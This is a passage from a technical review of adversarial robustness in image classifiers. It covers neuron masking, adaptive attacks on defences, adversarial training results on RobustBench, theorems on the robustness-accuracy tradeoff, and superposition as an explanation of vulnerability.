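In *DeepCloak*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017) assumed the opposite, that attacks work through features the network doesn't need. They attacked each training image, recorded how much each neuron in the last layer before the classifier changed, and added up each neuron's changes across the images. They then permanently set the neurons with the largest totals to zero, without retraining.

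In a 164-layer network for CIFAR-10, masking 1% of the 256 neurons (two or three neurons) raised accuracy under attack from 29.61% to 39.23% and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.3% to 93.72%. Masking more neurons gave a worse trade-off. A second 1% added about 3 points under attack but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points, and masking up to 6% brought no further gain. In two other CIFAR-10 networks, masking 10% of the neurons lowered clean accuracy by less than a point but raised accuracy under attack by only 3 to 4 points.

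The first few neurons masked may therefore have been almost unnecessary, but the later ones were needed. The gain is uncertain because Gao and colleagues used a simple one-step attack. An attacker who knew about the mask could design an attack that works through the unmasked neurons.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, gives a geometric reason why the last layer is hard to desensitise for free. A standard last layer scores a class by the dot product z·w, where z is the activation and w is the class's list of weights. If an attacker adds a change of length ε along w, the score changes by this fraction:

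ε ÷ (|z| × cos θ)

where |z| is the length of z and θ is the angle between z and w. In a standard ImageNet network, the average angle between an image's activation and the weights of its own class was 66.8°, with a cosine of 0.39. A change one tenth as long as the activation can therefore alter the score by about 25%. Wang compares this with a last layer that chooses the class whose average activation is nearest. In a network trained that way the typical angle was 74.3°, and the same relative change can alter the distance by at most 0.1 ÷ sin 74.3°, or about 10%.

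The less sensitive layer is harder to attack, but it also responds less to real differences between classes, which reach it as small changes in activation too. Wang notes that an earlier classifier of this type lost a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. This agrees with what Jetley and colleagues found in image space, where the sensitivity that helps the classifier tell classes apart also helps an attacker fool it.

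### Why a removal needs an adaptive attack

Researchers can easily overestimate what a removal has achieved. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. A step that sets activations to fixed values or makes an all-or-nothing choice can leave the attack without a usable gradient, so that it fails even though a successful change exists. Wang proposes a classifier that combines the two kinds of last layer and contains such a step, and warns that a standard test would give a false sense of security. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Wang computes attacks on substitute models without that step, then tries them on the real one.

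A good example is MeanSparse, a 2024 method on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. It takes a network that has already had adversarial training and suppresses small variations of its activations around their average. RobustBench lists accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced. For MeanSparse, the lowest figure comes from attacks that replace the suppression step, which obstructs the gradient, with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. All figures below are for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

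| Network and dataset | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Suppressing these variations with MeanSparse changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points in all three cases. But the adaptive attack eliminated the gain each time, leaving accuracy under attack slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

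*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that strengthening some activations in a CIFAR-10 network and weakening others raised its accuracy against a combination of attacks by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of accuracy on clean images.

### Adversarial training as removal by learning

Adversarial training avoids the main weakness of these tests because the network can learn substitutes for whatever it stops using. It also lowers accuracy, though by less than it used to, as RobustBench's CIFAR-10 figures show. The numbers in each network's name give its depth and width.

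| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial, 2021, with 1 million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| Adversarial, 2023, with 20 million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Adversarial, 2024, with 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

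The 2018 network from Madry and colleagues classified 44% of attacked images correctly, but its accuracy on clean images was more than 7 points lower than the ordinary network's. Between 2021 and 2023, the accuracy loss in networks with the same architecture as the ordinary one fell from about 7.5 points to 2.3, while their robustness increased. More and better synthetic images probably account for much of this, although the training methods also differed in other ways. Extra data could not have helped this much if the directions that attacks exploit were simply indispensable. Some of the early accuracy loss evidently came from having too few examples to learn good substitutes for them, which fits theories that robust learning needs more data.

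The 2024 network is still the best on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which has no entries from 2025 or 2026. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network in the table, but the comparison favors it because it is much larger and had far more training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust and ordinary networks more systematically, using 186 robust models from RobustBench. In the next table, the gap to the same architecture covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found an ordinary network with exactly that architecture.

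| Dataset and largest change | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean gap to same architecture | Mean gap to best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −17.88 |

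The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks also have better architectures. The column before it may understate the loss, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data. By either measure, the loss is largest on CIFAR-100, where a network has to make finer distinctions. The gap on ImageNet is narrowing. The average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while that of the best ordinary network rose from 87.54% to 91.00%.

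How much further could scale take this? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading CIFAR-10 network and tried to answer the question. They adversarially trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the loss. For synthetic images as good as real ones it reduces to

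L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss into accuracy under attack and predicted a ceiling of about 90%. Getting near it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so scale alone is not a practical route.

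Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. Their answers, together with labels from GPT-4, suggested that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, and some clearly showed a different one. The team estimated that people would score only 90.46% overall, even if they got every other attacked image right. The study was small, and the researchers were judging their own network's errors, but the estimate is close to the ceiling from the formula and offers an explanation for it. This means that at 8/255, some attacks on a robust network change what a person sees. A network that ignored such changes would also ignore real differences between classes, so removing every exploitable direction isn't desirable at this attack size.

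### Keeping the fragile features in a second network

Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered by combining the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 entry on RobustBench, does this. On CIFAR-100, it has an accuracy of 83.08% on clean images and 41.80% under adaptive attack, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the best single robust network.

Combining an ordinary network with a robust one gives better results than the deletion experiments would suggest. The ordinary network keeps the fragile features, which help with clean images, while the robust network limits the damage under attack. The combination requires running both networks, and it is still less accurate than the best ordinary network, which scores 96.08% on CIFAR-100.

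### Accuracy on other tasks

All these losses are in accuracy on the dataset the network was trained on. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman and colleagues (2020) adapted networks trained on ImageNet to other image datasets. Adversarially trained networks often did better on the new task than ordinary ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. A fragile pattern that helps separate ImageNet's classes may be useless for other classes, and a network that has learned not to rely on it may have learned something more general instead.

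Training on attacked images can raise accuracy on clean ones. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie et al., 2020) showed this with a method called AdvProp, which trains on clean and attacked ImageNet photographs together but gives each kind its own normalisation layers. These layers rescale activations using the average and spread of the data, which differ between clean and attacked images. Ordinary adversarial training uses one set of layers for both. With separate layers, accuracy on clean photographs rose by a little under a percentage point in a large network. AdvProp is designed to improve accuracy and uses only the clean layers at test time, so it isn't a defence against strong attacks. The result does suggest that some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from forcing one set of layers to handle both kinds of image.

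## Is a loss of accuracy mathematically unavoidable?

Whether a classifier must lose accuracy to become robust depends on the data. Theorems show that the loss is unavoidable under some assumptions about the data, however well the classifier is trained, and avoidable under others. Ordinary photographs may not require a loss. Robust image classifiers have become more accurate as researchers have trained them on more data, and much of the loss measured on photographs seems to come from the difficulty of learning a robust classifier with limited data and a limited network.

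### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a classification task simple enough to work out by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

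Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 3/√d, or 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean ηy and a variance of only 1/d, so its sign matches the label with probability

Φ(η√d) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.9%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Deleting the weak features leaves only the strong one, which is right 95% of the time. The deletion therefore costs almost 5 points of accuracy.

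An attacker who can change each feature by at most 2η, or 0.06, can't come close to flipping the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. But subtracting 2ηy from every weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, the mean it would have for the other class. Predicting the class from the average of the weak features is then correct only 0.1% of the time.

No cleverer combination of the features avoids the problem. Let e₁ be a classifier's error rate on unattacked examples whose strong feature agrees with the label, and e₂ its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. Then

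standard error = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂

Take an example with label +1 and a strong feature of +1. After the attack, its weak features look like those of a −1 example. The classifier can't distinguish it from an unattacked −1 example whose strong feature happens to disagree with the label. It has to answer +1 to be right about the attacked example, and that same answer is an error on the unattacked one. Its accuracy on attacked examples of this kind is therefore e₂. By the same reasoning, its accuracy is e₁ on attacked examples whose strong feature disagrees with the label. Other attacks may do even more damage, so

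robust accuracy ≤ p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁

A classifier with a standard error of δ does best under attack if it makes all its errors where the strong feature disagrees, so that e₁ = 0 and e₂ = δ/(1 − p). This gives the theorem:

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p)

With p at 0.95, the limit is 19δ.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
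| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

Each point of accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the accuracies in the last row. The proof holds for any type of classifier and any amount of training data, so a better network or a larger dataset would not prevent this loss.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. With ordinary training it got 98.38% of the training images right, but only 13.69% when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With adversarial training the figures were 94.05% and 76.05%. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. When the researchers used ordinary training on only the few most predictive pixels,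 the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, a 2018 paper, objects that the attack in the constructed task doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some merit, because an attack on a photograph is supposed to leave its class unchanged. In the constructed task, the attack makes the weak features favor the other class so strongly that even an observer who knew the exact probabilities would almost always choose the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, and suggest that this may be because people ignore brittle features that networks use. How far the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends on how much information about the class exists only in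 patterns that a small change can reverse.

### Two sources of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unattacked examples that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to move them across it.

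"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which reducing natural error, the error without an attack, increases the error that an attack adds. The inputs are points on a line divided into strips, with labels alternating from strip to strip. Each strip is as wide as the farthest an attack can move a point. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but an attack can push every point across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has no boundary. It is wrong on half the points with or without an attack, so its robust error is 50%.

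Their training method, TRADES, gives each part of the error its own term in the loss:

loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for a clean image x, y is the label, x′ is an attacked version of the image, and L measures disagreement. The term with the label rewards accuracy. The term with x′ rewards giving the attacked image the same output as the clean one, whether or not that output is correct, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images. 1/λ sets the weight of the term with x′. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight in a small CIFAR-10 network, using attacks that changed each pixel by up to about 8/255.

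| Weight on stability (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each point of accuracy gained under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by about 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3, but raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, where the attack size was 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points.

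The division itself does not force a tradeoff. Both errors can be zero if the classes are far enough apart that a boundary can separate them and stay farther from each example than the attacker can move that example.

### How far apart are the classes in real datasets?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which consists of a few broad groups of ImageNet classes.

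| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

An attack can make two images identical only if it can change each one by at least half the distance between them. In CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images with different labels is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such images.

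Yang and colleagues then proved that classes separated in this way allow a classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness. Suppose every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An attack smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They conclude that the tradeoff isn't intrinsic to image classification. Their theorem doesn't contradict the one by Tsipras and colleagues, which assumes that the two classes overlap because their weak features have normal distributions, which extend without limit.

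However, the distances are weaker evidence than they look. The theorem assumes a gap between all possible images of different classes, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any two samples are likely to be far apart in at least one of them. If we drew 50,000 examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues with d = 10,000, even the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature. That is far more than the attack size of 0.06, so the sample would look well separated, even though no classifier for the task can be both robust and very accurate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result carries over to the full distribution only if the datasets are representative of it.

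Human vision also supports this conclusion. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that if people can't perceive an attack, they are classifiers that are both robust and accurate. The argument is convincing for very small attacks but less so at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would correctly classify only about 90% of images altered to fool a robust network.

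### When the classes overlap

Even if photographs of different classes overlap, making a classifier robust to small attacks may reduce its accuracy only slightly. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier with that of the best classifier under attacks of size ε. They assumed two classes whose probabilities vary continuously and cross cleanly at the boundary, and put no limit on the classifier's complexity. Under these assumptions, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it may have corners. Both classes are about equally likely near the boundary, so moving it a short distance should add few errors.

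This doesn't remove the tradeoff in Tsipras and colleagues' task. The proof above covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the tradeoff as one for linear classifiers. The task's strong feature takes only two values, which Morris and colleagues' assumptions exclude. Their constant can also grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, so an attack that changes each feature only slightly may still move the boundary a long way.

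Their guarantee for limited training data is also far from practical. It can require as many as 1/ε³ᵈ samples, where d is again the number of dimensions. With ε at 0.1, that is 10³⁰ samples for data with only 10 dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) contains a theorem that supports the opposite answer. It concerns linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models, used here to classify points from overlapping normal distributions. Adversarial training lowers their standard accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case. The loss depends on the attack size and the shape of the distributions. Overlap can therefore make some loss unavoidable, but the loss may range from negligible to the 19-for-1 exchange above.

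### The extra data that robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that even when a robust and accurate classifier exists, learning it can take many more examples than learning one that is only accurate. In the paper's model, examples of one class scatter around a centre θ and those of the other around −θ. Each of the d coordinates of θ is about 1 in size, and the random noise in each coordinate of an example grows as the fourth root of d. A linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights reaches 99% standard accuracy.

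These weights consist mostly of noise when d is large. On a new example, the noise in the weights and the noise in the example are unrelated, so they largely cancel out when the classifier adds up the coordinates. An attacker can instead match the change to the weights in every coordinate, so that nothing cancels. The defence is to average over more examples, which reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n for n examples. Schmidt and colleagues showed that the number needed for attacks of size ε lies between

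c·ε²√d / log d and c′·ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. The lower limit applies to every learning method, but enough data removes the problem entirely, which is the essential difference from the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

Their experiments fit this account. A CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all its training images under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did. How much extra data is needed also depends on the kind of images. If every pixel is either black or white, rounding each one to the nearer of the two undoes any small attack, and robust learning then needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Adding such a step to a network greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST,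 whose images are nearly black and white, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues explain why robust accuracy is hard to reach, but not why clean accuracy falls. Raghunathan and colleagues show how clean accuracy can fall even when a perfect robust predictor exists and every added training example has the correct label. Suppose the target equals the first of an input's three coordinates, so the true weights are (1, 0, 0). The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), with the answer 0. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit this example, which are (0, 0, 0). Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 0).

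The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to 0.5. Suppose the first input's average square is 1. If the second input is typically three times as large, its average square is 9, and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.5. Correct but unrepresentative data has made the predictor worse. Adversarial training adds similar data, since attacked images lie close to the training images and provide little information about the rest of the distribution. The harm disappears once the examples cover every direction.

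### Using unlabelled images

Robust self-training deals with this by adding inputs from the rest of the distribution. It trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses that network to label a large set of unlabelled ones, and then trains a robust network on both. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the tradeoff in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data. The robust predictor's error on unperturbed inputs is no higher than the ordinary predictor's, and attacks don't increase it.

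*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives a related reason to expect this to work. It splits the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. The stability part depends on whether a network gives the same answer for an image and its attacked version. Checking this requires no label, so unlabelled images can supply most of the extra data.

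On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method with 500,000 unlabelled images and attacks of 8/255 per pixel.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
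| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding the unlabelled images to adversarial training raised accuracy by 4.5 points on clean images and by 12.7 points under attack. The adversarially trained network was still 3.4 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network, and 4.6 points less accurate than an ordinary network given the same unlabelled images. The experiment on real images therefore achieved only part of what the theorem guarantees for linear regression.

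More labelled data might not close the rest of the gap. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew. But Tsipras and colleagues found, particularly on MNIST, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that extra data can widen the gap in some cases.

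Better training can help without more data. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images, a gap of more than 16 points, compared with about 6 for an ordinary network. The network could fit the data, so its difficulty was generalising to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a version of robust self-training from 92.39% to 95.19%, close to the 96.66% of an ordinary network with dropout. Accuracy under a fairly simple attack also rose, from 51.39% to 55.22%.

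### The extra parameters that robustness needs

A network may also be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied functions that fit noisy training data closely. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For n training examples with d dimensions and a network with k parameters, they proved that this constant is at least about

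√(nd/k)

ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters, but a network of that size has a constant of at least about √d, so a small change to the input can have a large effect. Making the constant independent of the dimension takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

The proof starts with a single smooth function chosen independently of the data. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs, a property called isoperimetry. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has only about an exp(−nd/L²) chance of matching the random part of the labels. A network with k parameters can represent roughly exp(k) distinct functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For at least one of them to fit, k must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula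 above.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate how many parameters a robust network needs on real datasets, though they call these estimates highly speculative. They replace d with a smaller effective dimension because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST, the estimate is 1 million to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

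Theorists have since relaxed several of the law's assumptions. *Does Order Matter* (February 2026) lists versions for data without isoperimetry and for loss functions used in classification. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers that output only a class, which have no meaningful Lipschitz constant. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers a broader family of data distributions. Bubeck and Sellke had to assume that the weights aren't extremely large, and they constructed three-layer networks that violate the law without this limit. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that, up to a logarithmic factor, the law holds for two-layer networks of a common type whatever their weights.

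These results show that large networks are needed in more cases, but none shows that robustness must reduce accuracy on new images. The original law applies only to networks that fit their training data so closely that they also fit some of the noise in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier could avoid the law. Stopping early worked for Nakkiran's network trained on black and white images.

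### Which losses are necessary?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that removing fragile features must reduce accuracy for some data distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also states the tradeoff only for certain distributions. Nobody has shown that photographs have such a distribution, or how large the unavoidable loss would be if they do.

Removing exploitable directions also lowers accuracy with present data and methods, even in the best robust networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some of this loss is avoidable, since training on unlabelled images and using dropout have each recovered part of it.

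Making a network more robust does not always reduce its accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about 10% of their width. An ordinary network got 94.6% of clean images right and 0.2% of attacked ones. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised these figures to 95.0% and 73.9%, and robust self-training raised them further, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

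## Do exploitable directions arise because networks store overlapping features?

The theorems on robustness and accuracy concern the data and the size of the network. They don't identify what an attack exploits inside the network. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, and an attacker can use the overlaps to create a false signal. This explains attacks on small artificial networks very well. The evidence from real image classifiers is mixed, and ordinary training can produce much the same weakness in a network that has enough dimensions for every feature.

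### How small overlaps add up

With v again standing for a feature's direction and a for its strength, a later layer that reads feature j from an activation h gets

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the strength of feature j itself. The sum is interference, the false signal from other features that are present at the same time, each weighted by its overlap with feature j.

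A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles. If it stores 100 features in directions spread as evenly as possible, two of them typically overlap by about 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees. This overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, because most features are absent from any given input. If one other feature is present with a strength of 0.5, it changes the reading of the first feature by only 0.1. The network can filter out changes this small by subtracting a threshold and setting negative results to zero.

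Now suppose an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the reading, so together they add 0.99. The network reads feature j as fully present, although the attacker has not changed it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the reading by about 0.1. This is the argument Goodfellow and colleagues made about thousands of pixels, applied to features inside the network.

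The 99 changes have a combined length of about 0.5. A change of the same length applied only to feature j itself would raise its reading by 0.5, so in this example the overlaps roughly double what an attacker can achieve.

### Overlap and vulnerability in toy networks

The idea goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then rebuild it:

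h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b holds the thresholds. When most features were present in most inputs, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions and left out the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated arrangements.

Without superposition, the effective weights for rebuilding the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can alter the rebuilt feature by changing the others. Elhage and colleagues tested attacks a tenth as long as the average input and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. More data may not help, because superposition can be the best way to store rare features even with unlimited data. In that case,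 they pointed out, a robust network would have to store fewer features and would perform worse. Adversarial training did reduce superposition, but eliminating it took large attacks, 80% as long as the input. They were reluctant to say how much of this carries over to real networks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in 10% to 100% of inputs. Rarer features led to more superposition and more vulnerability, which had a correlation of about 0.99 under the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues used. Networks trained partly on attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, features overlapped half as much on average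 in the robust network as in the ordinary one.

The amount of superposition didn't fully explain how vulnerable a network was. Vulnerability dipped where networks stored features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others. If so, a network could gain some robustness by rearranging its features instead of losing them.

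Stevinson and colleagues worked with classification, which is closer to the usual setting for adversarial examples. Each input lists amounts of evidence for k classes, the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total, and the network has to squeeze the input through m dimensions. The right answer is easy to recompute after any change, so an attack counts as a success only if it alters the network's answer and leaves the right one alone. They proved that the best attack of a given length, for raising class t over class s, is proportional to

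Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and each w is the direction along which the network reads a class. The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with wₜ − wₛ.

Attacks found by following the gradient matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions had similarities of about zero. The close match is less impressive because, in a linear network, the formula is itself the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Two attacks without access to the gradient also pointed partly in the predicted direction, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest network.

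Varying the compression, meaning the number of classes per dimension, gives better evidence. With one class per dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Accuracy under attack fell steeply as the number of classes per dimension increased.

| Accuracy under attack | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
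|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Overlaps can also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, the networks arranged their directions differently and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when the classes appeared in linked pairs, and to 98% when correlations across all the classes pushed every network towards the same arrangement. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't affect transfer, because the attack depends only on the overlaps. Networks trained on similar data may share overlaps as well as the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues used to explain transfer.

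### Evidence from real image classifiers

Researchers can't count the features in a real network directly. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet18 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could rebuild its activations from a given number of features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate. This evidence is indirect, because a robust network responds less to fine detail, which might make its activations simpler whether or not its features overlap less.

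Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features slightly. A weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. They acknowledge that they had no way to vary superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it makes a network robust.

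Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different answer with another measure. They calculated each feature's share p of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

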